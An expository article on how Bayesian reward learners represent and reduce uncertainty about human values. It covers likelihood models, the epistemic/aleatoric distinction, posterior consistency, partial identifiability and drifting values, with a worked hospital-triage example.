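# Reducible and irreducible uncertainty about values in machines that learn what people want

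## What does it mean for a machine to be uncertain about values?

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called a *reward learner* infers what people want from evidence such as what they do, which of two options they pick, and how they answer questions. It represents what they want as a reward function (economists call this a utility function), which gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes.

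Some reward learners choose the single reward function that best fits the evidence. A Bayesian reward learner instead keeps a range of candidate reward functions, called *value hypotheses*, and assigns a probability to each. The machine is uncertain about values when no single hypothesis has nearly all the probability. The theory does not depend on whether anything inside the machine resembles human doubt.

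The case for keeping a range of possible reward functions goes back to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which describes an expert who moves among four states. From state s1, the expert's preferred action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4, and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any one of these three states would explain this behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir argued that typical evidence is too limited to identify a single reward function, so the learner needs a probability distribution over the possibilities.

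*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) gives two medical uses for that distribution: identifying situations for which the learner has seen no demonstrations, and allowing cautious behaviour where a mistake could hurt a patient. A learner that is still unsure may also have a reason to let a person approve or stop what it proposes.

### From answers to probabilities

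A Bayesian reward learner starts from a *prior*, its probabilities before any data. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the designer has no other information, and a prior concentrated around zero when most states have negligible reward. For planning problems, where only a few goal states matter, they prefer a prior with peaks at the low and high ends of the reward range.

The learner also needs a *likelihood*: for each value hypothesis, the probability of every answer people might give if that hypothesis were true. This is the only bridge between what people say and what they value, so a lot rests on it. For comparisons between two options the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed for ranking things from paired contests. If r is the reward function, then

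P(A preferred to B | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a 0.5 probability of preferring A, a difference of 1.39 gives 0.8, and a difference of 2.20 gives 0.9. Under this model, people make mistakes, and they make more when the rewards are close.

The same formula underlies the standard method for training language models on human comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that the formula assumes that only differences in reward affect the answer and that preferences are not circular. They add that real people violate both assumptions and that different annotators want different things. The formula is therefore a convenient approximation, and the learner's probabilities are only as good as that approximation.

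Where the evidence consists of actions, designers use a softmax form:

P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward, measured by r, that a person can expect after taking action a in situation s. The sum runs over every action b open to them. The number β expresses how reliably people choose the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action. With two actions and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with Q in place of r.

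To apply Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the likelihood of the answer it received under that hypothesis, then divides by the sum of those products over all the hypotheses. The result, called the *posterior*, becomes the prior for the next answer. With two hypotheses, a person can calculate the posterior by hand. For realistic reward functions, programmers usually can't compute it exactly and have to approximate it, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

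### The hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital has too little of a treatment for everyone who needs it, and a program called the assistant ranks patients to receive it. Its designers have narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses about what the people at the hospital want. Hypothesis L is that they want to save the most life-years, and hypothesis W is that they want to treat the worst-off patient first. Each has a prior probability of 0.5. The assistant learns by describing two patients, A and B, to a member of staff and asking who should go first.

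| Question | The two patients | Chance of picking A under L | Chance of picking A under W | Probability of L after the answer "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | A would gain more years, B is sicker | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Agreeing | A is sicker and would also gain more years | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Toss-up | A and B are equally sick and would gain equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the answer is A each time. For the discriminating question, Bayes' rule gives L a posterior of (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. For the agreeing question it gives (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5, and for the toss-up it gives (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The assistant learned nothing from the agreeing answer, which was easy to predict, or from the toss-up answer, which was impossible to predict. An answer changes the posterior only through the ratio between the two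 likelihoods, which is 4 for the discriminating question and 1 for the other two.

The ratio depends on how reliable the designers assume people are. In the softmax form, doubling β would square the ratio, from 4 to 16, and one answer would raise the probability of L to 0.94. Setting β to zero would make all answers to a question equally likely.

The assistant must also choose a policy. Policy l ranks patients by life-years, policy w ranks them by how badly off they are, and policy c is a compromise. The payoffs below measure how good each policy is under each hypothesis.

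| Policy | Payoff if L is true | Payoff if W is true | Expected payoff when L has probability 0.5 | Expected payoff when L has probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| w | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| c | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Under the prior, the compromise policy, c, has the highest expected payoff. After one discriminating answer in favour of A, policy l does. The assistant does best with l when the probability of L is above 0.7, with w when it is below 0.3, and with c in between. Averaging payoffs like this is justified more generally, because Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner minimises its expected loss by following the policy that is optimal for the average reward function under its posterior.

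### Lack of knowledge and randomness in the answers

The assistant cannot predict the answer to either a toss-up question or a discriminating question, so it gives A a probability of 0.5 in both cases. The reasons differ, and machine learning has standard names for the two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge, comes from not knowing something. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, comes from randomness in the answers themselves. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, survey the many attempts to make the distinction precise.

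The most common method measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits, and splits it into two parts. The aleatoric part is the entropy that would remain, on average, if the learner knew which hypothesis was true. The epistemic part is the rest. Before asking, the assistant has 1 bit of uncertainty about the toss-up answer and 0.47 bits about the agreeing answer, all of it aleatoric. It also has 1 bit about the discriminating answer, of which 0.72 bits are aleatoric and 0.28 are epistemic. Those 0.28 bits are also how much the assistant can expect to learn about L and W from that answer.

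Textbooks often add that more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Critics dispute this claim.

Critics' oldest complaint about the distinction between reducible (epistemic) and irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty is that it depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which looks random until someone knows the coin's full physical state, at which point the randomness turns out to have been ignorance. Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, conclude that one can tell the two apart only relative to a model and the data at hand. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), the aleatoric label groups together randomness that a richer model could explain and randomness that belongs to the underlying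 theory.

The toss-up question shows how this could happen in the hospital. Suppose that nurses always pick A and surgeons always pick B. A model that ignores profession treats the answers as coin flips, and a model that includes it predicts them perfectly. (Neither model learns anything about L and W from them, so removing the randomness would not help the assistant with its real problem.)

Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on what the learner may observe. In engineering, *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classed uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, and as aleatory if not. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) applies this distinction to chatbots. If a user asks for the release date of the first Harry Potter film without naming a country,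 a chatbot can't determine the date by thinking longer about the question, but it can find out if it is able to ask which country the user means.

Kirchhof and colleagues also show that researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. Suppose a learner has ruled out all but two models, and these make opposite predictions, much like L and W. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining models disagree would call it maximal, while those who measure it by how many models remain would call it close to zero.

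*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves the complaint about observation. A hidden bit determines the labels in one region, the informative one, and has no effect in another, where the labels are coin flips. All the training data come from the coin-flip region. By the standard entropy measure, the uncertainty about the informative region is then entirely epistemic, yet more data from the coin-flip region does not reduce it, while one observation from the informative region removes it. The standard measure therefore contradicts the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more training data would remove. In a noisy version, the hidden bit only shifts the odds of each label. With a noise level of 0.2, this version matches the hospital assistant exactly, with toss-up questions in one region and discriminating questions in the other.

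A defender of the textbooks can reply that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data or other. Young answers that this concedes the point, because reducibility then depends on which data the learner may collect. This matters in practice because if a system reports epistemic uncertainty as a single number, its operators cannot tell whether they need more data or different data.

Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree, but this estimate can be far too low. Young tested it with eight small networks on the noisy construction, at a noise level of 0.1. With more training, their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the true epistemic term stayed at 0.368, because the networks had all converged on the same hedged prediction. This is a toy problem, but low disagreement is poor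 evidence that a learner has found out what people value.

The old terms are still useful for describing where uncertainty comes from, as Kirchhof and colleagues agree. But it is a mistake to infer from the source whether the uncertainty will go away, and that question needs separate terms.

### Whether the uncertainty can shrink, and whether it matters

Uncertainty is *reducible* if some observation available to the learner would lower it on average. A single answer can still raise it. Suppose the assistant has reached a probability of 0.8 for L and then hears B in reply to another discriminating question. Its probability for L drops back to 0.5, and its uncertainty about L and W rises from 0.72 bits to 1. On average, though, a second discriminating answer lowers that uncertainty from 0.72 bits to 0.54.

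Uncertainty is *irreducible* if no available observation would be expected to reduce it, so a claim of irreducibility must specify which observations are possible. Suppose the hospital's ethics board forbids questions that set life-years against severity, so the assistant can ask only agreeing and toss-up questions. Its uncertainty between L and W is then irreducible, and even after ten thousand answers its posterior will equal the prior its designers chose. If the board lifts the ban, the same uncertainty becomes reducible.

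Some uncertainty falls between these cases because it can be reduced, but only slowly. Young's bounds cover a learner that draws its questions at random and only occasionally gets an informative one. If one question in a thousand is discriminating and the rest are toss-ups, then on average at least a quarter of the assistant's original epistemic uncertainty about a discriminating answer remains after 1,300 answers. Over a realistic number of questions, that learner could easily be mistaken for one whose uncertainty is irreducible.

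The learner can resolve each part of *recurring* uncertainty, but more keeps appearing because values change or new situations arise. Ramachandran and Amir assumed an expert whose policy stays the same over time, which lets a learner multiply old and new evidence together, giving both equal weight. Suppose instead that the hospital has a 10% chance each year of switching from L to W or back. An assistant that has reached a probability of 0.8 for L and asks nothing more should lower it to 0.74 after one year and 0.69 after two. That is below 0.7, so the compromise is once again its best policy. Asking again would help, but the assistant would have to ask once more a few years later.

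Uncertainty is *decision-relevant*, whether or not it can be reduced, if it lies between hypotheses that recommend different actions in a case the learner will face. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) builds its account on this idea, defining uncertainty as the loss that a decision-maker expects from the best action available under its current beliefs. How much of that loss can be reduced depends on the loss function, the learning method and the policy for collecting data.

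Their measure gives very different results in the two cases below, both of which involve the assistant under the ethics board's ban. In both, L and W each have a probability of 0.5, and no permitted question will change that. The loss is the payoff that the assistant forgoes by not knowing which hypothesis is true.

In the first case, as in the agreeing question, whichever patient is sickest would also gain the most years, so L and W rank the same person first. The assistant loses nothing by treating that person, so its uncertainty is zero by this measure, even though it still has a full bit of irreducible entropy about what the hospital values.

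In the second case the assistant must choose between life-years and severity, and the payoff table applies. It picks the compromise and scores 7. Had it known which hypothesis was true, it would have scored 10, so this irreducible uncertainty reduces its score by 3 points in every such decision. The loss depends on the options as much as on the probabilities. With no compromise available, the assistant would lose 5 points on average, and with a compromise that scored 9.9 under both hypotheses, it would lose 0.1 points.

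## When does a learner's uncertainty about values shrink away?

If the ethics board lifts its ban on discriminating questions, ten answers are usually enough for the hospital assistant to settle whether L (save the most life-years) or W (treat the worst-off first) is true. Statisticians call this *posterior consistency*, which means that as data accumulate, nearly all the posterior probability ends up on the truth, or within any chosen distance of it. Two mid-twentieth-century theorems give conditions for it, and a reward learner that stays uncertain forever usually violates one of those conditions.

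### What the consistency theorems require

Under the first theorem, the learner's posterior concentrates on the truth with probability 1 if the true hypothesis is a random draw from the learner's own prior, different hypotheses assign different probabilities to the data, and the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Joseph Doob published the theorem in 1949 with only an outline of a proof, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full proof.

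The first supposition is the weak point, because the prior defines "probability 1" here. The theorem holds even if learning fails on any set of hypotheses to which the prior gives no probability. If the designers had given L a prior of 1, Doob's theorem would still apply, and the assistant would keep assigning L a probability of 1 whatever the staff answered. Miller replies that this is an objection to a badly chosen prior. If a finite list of numbers describes each hypothesis and the prior density is positive everywhere, the exceptions have zero volume in the space of hypotheses. He concedes that the theorem cannot be used to determine whether a particular hypothesis is an exception, and that the exceptions can be numerous when the list is infinite.

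In the mid-1960s Lorraine Schwartz proved that, for a particular truth, the posterior concentrates on the right predictions if the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of that truth, meaning the hypotheses whose predictions come very close to the true ones. To learn the right values too, the learner also needs the hypotheses to be identifiable, so that no other values predict the same data.

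In *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025) argue that identifiability is the main requirement for posterior consistency in models with finitely many parameters, and that the smoothness conditions statisticians have relied on since the 1970s are stricter than necessary. Their result needs a slightly stronger version of identifiability, which also rules out sequences of hypotheses that stay far from the truth while their predictions get ever closer to the true ones. They show that, for continuous data, such sequences can exist only if the model contains probability densities that oscillate ever more rapidly around the true one, which a modeller would more or less have to include on purpose. The realistic concern for a reward learner is therefore ordinary non-identifiability, where two different reward functions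 predict the same answers.

### How fast a false hypothesis loses

Neither theorem gives a speed, but Bayes' rule does. Taking logarithms turns the product of likelihood ratios into a sum:

log [P(L | data) / P(W | data)] = log [P(L) / P(W)] + Σ log [P(answer | L) / P(answer | W)]

If L is true, each term of the sum has the same average value,

D = Σ P(answer | L) × log [P(answer | L) / P(answer | W)]

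where the sum runs over the possible answers. D is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of W from L, and it measures how much evidence one answer carries against W on average. By the law of large numbers, n answers contribute about nD, so the odds against W grow roughly as exp(nD).

For the discriminating question, D = 0.8 × log 4 + 0.2 × log(1/4) = 0.83 nats. Ten typical answers would be eight for A and two for B. Each A multiplies the odds by 4 and each B divides them by 4, so the odds become 4⁸ / 4² = 4096 to 1, which equals exp(10D). On a toss-up question D is zero, so the odds stay at 1 to 1.

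| What the assistant asks | D per answer, in nats | Typical number of answers to reach 4096 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminating questions | 0.83 | 10 |
| The same, with β doubled | 2.45 | 4 |
| The same, with 30% of answers replaced by coin flips | 0.38 | 22 |
| One discriminating question per thousand toss-ups | 0.00083 | 10,000 |
| Discriminating questions, but the rival predicts A with probability 0.75 instead of 0.2 | 0.007 | 1,190 |
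| Toss-up or agreeing questions only | 0 | never |

These figures are typical. Even after ten discriminating answers, there is a 0.6% chance that the odds favour W when L is true.

Surprisingly few answers can overcome a very low prior. If the designers had started with odds of a million to one against L, about 17 discriminating answers would bring the assistant to even odds. Only a prior of exactly zero can never be overcome, however many answers the assistant gets.

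Random answers also do less harm than one might expect if the learner allows for them. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) studies software that ranks school essays by asking teachers which of two is better. In simulations with moderate noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices had little effect on the ranking.

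The row with the close rival matters more in practice because real reward functions have weights that vary continuously, so some rival is always very near the truth. The divergence between two nearby hypotheses is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between them, so n answers can eliminate only rivals further away than some multiple of 1/√n. The width of the posterior therefore shrinks like 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as many answers. The probability of being wrong by more than any fixed amount still falls exponentially. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this exponential fall for a Bradley-Terry learner that infers how much weight a user gives to different qualities of a text.

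Choosing questions well can make a learner's uncertainty shrink at a higher exponential rate, but not faster than exponentially. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves such a limit for a machine that is learning how its environment works, whichever actions it tries.

A learner can become confident in the wrong values, because the true values may not be among its hypotheses. Shen and colleagues show that the posterior still concentrates in that case. It settles on the hypothesis that comes closest to predicting the answers, and the mix of questions can affect which hypothesis that is.

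### When the evidence runs out early

Doob's theorem assumes that all the observations come from one distribution. People's answers to a learner's questions rarely do, and *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives a case where a Doob-type theorem fails for observations that are independent but not identically distributed.

Suppose that the pairs of patients in the hospital example become more and more alike, so that each question provides half the expected evidence of the one before. The first question contributes 0.83 nats and the second 0.42, and the total never exceeds 1.66. Every question helps distinguish L from W, but even after infinitely many of them the typical odds are only about 5 to 1.

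A learner that picks its own questions departs further from Doob's assumptions, because each question then depends on earlier answers. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that a Bayesian Bradley-Terry posterior still concentrates if the true scores stay fixed and information keeps accumulating in every direction. It does so at the 1/√n rate if the average information per comparison stabilizes. Comparing each pair of items in at least some minimum share of the questions, indefinitely, provides enough information. The theorem doesn't show that a given rule for choosing questions meets this requirement, so they add a small chance of asking about a random pair. Otherwise, a rule that always asks the question that currently seems most informative might permanently stop comparing some pairs.

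### What remains when answers reveal only part of the truth

Suppose now that the data are unlimited but depend on only one part of what the learner wants to know. Call that part φ and the rest ψ. Since the likelihood involves φ alone, Bayes' rule gives

P(φ, ψ | data) ∝ P(data | φ) × P(φ) × P(ψ | φ)

Summing over ψ gives P(φ | data) ∝ P(data | φ) × P(φ). Dividing the first expression by the second leaves

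P(ψ | φ, data) = P(ψ | φ)

The learner may find out φ exactly, but its probabilities for ψ given φ stay the same as in the prior. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, describes this as the drawback of doing Bayesian analysis on such a model. The analysis is always possible if the prior is a proper probability distribution, but some quantities will have identical priors and posteriors.

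Suppose the hospital example has a third hypothesis, H, that the staff want to save the most *healthy* life-years. If every patient in the questions would recover fully, H and L predict the same answers. With priors of 0.3 for L, 0.2 for H and 0.5 for W, after eight answers for A and two for B, W has a probability of about 0.0002, L has 0.6 and H has 0.4. The ratio of L to H is still 3 to 2, as the designers set it.

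However, the probability of L has doubled, from 0.3 to 0.6, although no answer favoured it over H. It rose because W became less likely, and the probability W lost was split between L and H. An operator who watched only the probability of L could easily conclude that the assistant was learning that the staff care about life-years in general, and expect the rise to continue.

The same thing happens with continuous quantities. Suppose the staff want a drug partly because it relieves pain and partly because it lengthens life. Let a and b be the strengths of these two wishes, measured relative to an average hospital, and let the learner's prior treat them as independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Every drug in the questions does both things equally well, so the answers reveal only a + b. One can write

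a = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2

Under the prior, the sum and the difference are independent and each has variance 2, so each term on the right has variance 0.5. Once the learner knows the sum exactly, the first term has no variance left, but the second still has variance 0.5. The variance of a therefore falls from 1 to 0.5 and no lower.

If each answer gives the sum with noise of variance 1, the variance of a after n answers is 0.5 + 0.5/(2n + 1). It is 0.67 after one answer, 0.52 after ten and 0.502 after a hundred. The early drop is a poor guide to what more answers of the same kind would achieve, because they can never bring the variance below 0.5. An answer about a drug that only relieves pain would bring it below 0.5 immediately.

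The remaining uncertainty also depends on the prior. Suppose a + b turns out to be 2, and a second designer had assumed that b hardly varies between hospitals, with a variance of 0.01. With the same unlimited data, the first learner's 95% interval for a runs from −0.4 to 2.4, and the second's runs from 1.8 to 2.2. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that when the hypotheses are identifiable, two people who start from different priors end up agreeing, apart from exceptions like those in Doob's theorem. Here they may still disagree, which is why *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, a paper on economic models, treats a mistaken prior as a more serious concern under partial identification.

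The second learner's interval for a is narrow because of what it assumed about b. Even the first learner's interval excludes values that the data allow, since a could be 50 if b were −48. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) derives the large-sample posterior when the data determine only some of the parameters, and uses it to analyse how Bayesian intervals differ from frequentist ones, which do not rely on a prior.

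One way around the problem is to put a prior only on what the data can determine. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) does this for models of choice. It uses the probabilities of the observed choices to find the set of parameters compatible with them. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the true set, and an empty set suggests that the model is wrong. For the drug, the result would be the line a + b = 2, with no probabilities assigned to the points along it. This avoids false confidence, but a learner that has to act must still choose among those points.

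When there are many values to learn, a learner's evidence can leave most of the possible differences between users untested. Shen and colleagues inferred the weights that users give to measures of quality, with up to 29 measures for summaries of radiology reports. Those 29 weights sum to 1, so they can vary in 28 independent directions. Each comparison gives evidence about at most one new direction, so after ten comparisons at least 18 directions have no direct evidence, and repeating similar comparisons adds no evidence about them. In simulations where the learner's model was correct and the true weights were drawn from its own prior, its stated uncertainty was about right. Averaged over three tasks, its nominal 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons. In directions without evidence, though, the accuracy of the intervals depends on that prior being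 right.

### From one reward function to a class of them

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, gave what they describe as the first proof of posterior concentration for a Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which infers rewards from an expert's behaviour. The proof came sixteen years after Ramachandran and Amir introduced the approach. The new method, kernel density Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, estimates the likelihood from demonstrations by other experts whose reward functions are already known, giving more weight to those whose rewards resemble the hypothesis being tested. It therefore does not need to assume a softmax formula for the expert's choices.

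Like Schwartz's theorem, this one requires a prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, and it also requires both sets of demonstrations to grow without limit. The posterior then concentrates on an *equivalence class*, meaning all the reward functions that predict the same behaviour as the true one. Within the class, the relative probabilities stay as the prior set them, for the reason derived above.

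In one experiment, an expert in a five-by-five grid headed for a reward in the top right corner. An agent following the average of the learned reward functions would also go to that corner, although the average had the wrong rewards in some other squares. Mandyam and colleagues attributed those errors to the difficulty of estimating 25 separate rewards. The errors are harmless for imitating the expert in that grid, but they might not be in a different grid where the agent's route depended on those squares.

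The requirement for known reward functions is hard to meet. Mandyam and colleagues suggest that doctors' notes can supply them, because the notes record the goals of treatment. For human values more broadly, nobody has a set of known reward functions, and the proof requires a set that covers the whole space of possible ones.

The 2023 theorem gives no rate, but *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves one for a method that produces a single best estimate instead of a posterior. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The error itself therefore falls as 1/√n, the same rate as before. When actions have predictable effects and the model is correct, no method can do much better.

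They also show that two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in a certain subspace, along which the loss function is flat. This subspace is the same whatever the true weights are, so designers who know the environment and the features could in principle work out, before collecting any demonstrations, which differences in values will stay hidden.

How much a learner expects to learn is a less reliable guide. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove, in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that when a machine explores an environment in search of information, its expected gain falls to zero as it becomes certain of how the environment works. But the expected gain can also be zero when a learner doesn't know the answer, as with the toss-up questions.

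### When values keep moving

All these theorems assume a single fixed target. There may be no such target when answers are pooled from people who disagree, and there is none when a person's values change. Suppose that one of the staff's values, such as how much extra weight they give to children, drifts as a random walk. It moves by a random amount with variance 0.01 between one answer and the next, and each answer measures it with noise of variance 1.

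Let P be the learner's variance just after an answer. Drift raises it to P + 0.01, and the next answer lowers it to (P + 0.01)/(P + 1.01). In the long run the two effects balance, so

P = (P + 0.01)/(P + 1.01), which simplifies to P² + 0.01P − 0.01 = 0

The positive solution is P = 0.095. If the value did not change, a learner with a prior variance of 1 would reach that variance after about ten answers, and further answers would reduce it towards zero. With drift, the variance is still no lower than 0.095 after ten thousand answers.

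Here every answer still cuts the variance, from 0.105 to 0.095, but drift then restores what the answer removed. This makes the uncertainty recurring, unlike in the drug example, where further answers eventually do nothing. Asking more can lower the floor, but with diminishing returns. The floor is roughly the square root of the drift variance times the noise variance, so four independent answers in each period instead of one would only roughly halve it, from 0.095 to about 0.045.

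Old answers also become less informative. In the long run, the learner should give each new answer a weight of about 9.5% in its estimate, and an answer's influence halves after about seven more answers. If the learner stops asking, the variance of its estimate rises by 0.01 per period and passes 0.5 after 41 periods.

The danger is that a learner will assume a changing value is fixed. It then weights all its answers equally, and after a thousand of them it reports a variance of 0.001. Its mean squared error is about 3.3, worse than if it had used only the latest answer. Jayasinghe and colleagues mention a version of the Bradley-Terry model whose scores can change over time, but their convergence proof, like the others here, requires fixed scores.

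## Which differences in values can no amount of data reveal?

The hospital assistant could not tell L (save the most life-years) from H (save the most *healthy* life-years) because every patient in its questions would recover fully. Questions about patients who would not recover fully would have distinguished the two. Other differences in values cannot be detected from some kinds of evidence, whichever patients the assistant asks about. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies these differences for the most common kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data.

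### Ambiguity and tolerance

Skalse and colleagues describe a source of evidence as a function f, which takes a reward function R and returns everything that unlimited data from that source would show. If the source is people's choices, f(R) is the full list of choice probabilities for someone whose values are R. When f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can separate R₁ from R₂. f therefore sorts all reward functions into equivalence classes, a sorting which they call its *invariance partition*.

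What the designers want to do with the reward function is a second function, g. If they want the best policy, g(R) is the set of policies that are optimal for R. The ambiguity in the data is harmless exactly when, for every pair of reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The intended use then *tolerates* the ambiguity. Under the ethics board's ban, the assistant's decisions tolerated the ambiguity between L and W (treat the worst-off first) only when the sickest patient would also gain the most years.

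Anything a learner computes from f(R) is at least as ambiguous as f(R). A better algorithm can't recover a difference that the source has lost, so designers need either another source or an extra assumption.

### Three changes that behaviour can hide

Many decisions involve several steps. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ by taking action a, and let γ be a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives n steps later counts γⁿ times as much.

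*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number:

R′ = cR, with c > 0

If two treatments are worth 10 and 4, doubling both values makes them 20 and 8, and the first is still better. Under the softmax formula, the odds of choosing the first rise from exp(6β) to exp(12β). A learner can detect this change if β is known, but not otherwise, because halving β would cancel the doubling exactly.

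*Potential shaping* moves reward earlier or later in time. It uses a function Φ that gives each situation a number:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a patient can have an operation now, worth 5, or first spend a month on uncomfortable preparation, worth −1, which makes the operation worth 8. With γ = 0.9, preparing is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, which is better than 5. Now let Φ be −10 for a prepared patient and 0 otherwise. The reward for preparing becomes −1 − 9 = −10, and the reward for the later operation becomes 8 + 10 = 18. The total is still −10 + 0.9 × 18 = 6.2. A second patient who finds the preparation ten times as unpleasant, and cares more than twice as much about the result, therefore makes the same choices as the first with the same probabilities.

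*Redistribution over successor states* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) R′(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′)

Both sums run over the outcomes s′. Suppose a drug cures half of all patients and causes a complication in the other half, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 3. If a cure is worth 10 and a complication −2, giving the drug is worth 4 on average. If a cure is worth −2 and a complication 10, giving the drug is still worth 4 on average. Doctors with either set of values would give the drug equally often, because they choose whether to give it, but not its outcome.

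### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse and colleagues proved the results in this table. The last column is for a learner that will act in the same environment that produced the data.

| Evidence, in unlimited amounts | What it leaves open | Enough to find a best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax behaviour, with β known | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Optimal behaviour, showing every best action in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
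| Noisy comparisons of any two sequences of events | Rewards for impossible events | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting point, and rewards for events that nobody can reach | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of any two sequences of events | Scaling and rewards for impossible events, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero | Not always |

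Many reward functions can explain the same optimal behaviour. If doctors always choose surgery over both medication and rest, any reward function that ranks surgery first fits their choices. An observer cannot tell from these choices whether the doctors prefer medication to rest, which would matter if surgery became unavailable.

In the last row, people who make no mistakes provide less information than people who do, because in the Bradley-Terry formula the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the difference in reward. Without mistakes, a learner may see only the order of the outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 4 and 0. An even gamble between the best and the worst is worth 5, so it beats the middle outcome. If the outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0 instead, their order is the same, but the middle outcome beats the gamble. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage of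 noisy answers depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and real mistakes may not follow the formula.

Comparisons can also separate the two sets of values in the drug example, since people can say whether they prefer a cure or a complication. One kind of evidence can therefore resolve ambiguity that another leaves. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever neither is strictly more informative than the other, although they find that most sources leave similar ambiguities if the environment stays fixed.

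### Why a harmless ambiguity can become harmful

Suppose the manufacturer improves the drug so that it cures 90% of patients. If a cure is worth 10 and a complication −2, giving the drug is now worth 8.8. If the values are swapped, it is worth −0.8, and leaving the patient untreated is better. When the cure rate was 50%, the same action was best under both reward functions, so a learner that had watched doctors use only the old drug would have no evidence about which function is right.

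The general theorem applies to any action whose outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one. For any number, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives that action exactly that average reward in the new environment. In the drug example, we can find this function by solving two equations for the values of a cure and a complication, one for the average reward at the old cure rate and one for the average at the new rate.

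Skalse and Abate (2024) strengthened the result in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they are opposites. Every group of indistinguishable reward functions contains pairs whose distance becomes arbitrarily close to 1 when the environment changes, however small the change. In their example, an agent on a grid slips diagonally two times in three. One reward function favours moving right and the other favours moving left, but the slipping makes them equivalent, whereas they are opposites on a grid without slipping.

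These are worst-case results that allow rewards of any size. If the cure rate rises only from 50% to 51%, a reward function that makes the drug worth 0 must assign −196 to a cure and 204 to a complication. If the designers can assume that every reward lies between −10 and 10, the drug's average value at the new rate must be between 3.88 and 4.12, and giving it is still right. At a cure rate of 90%, the same assumption allows any average value from −0.8 to 8.8. In this example, a modest limit on the size of rewards therefore protects the learner against small changes in the cure rate, but not large ones.

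The theorem also assumes that rewards depend on the outcome. If they depended only on the situation and the action, redistribution would change nothing. Such rewards would be an odd assumption for a hospital, where people care whether the treatment works.

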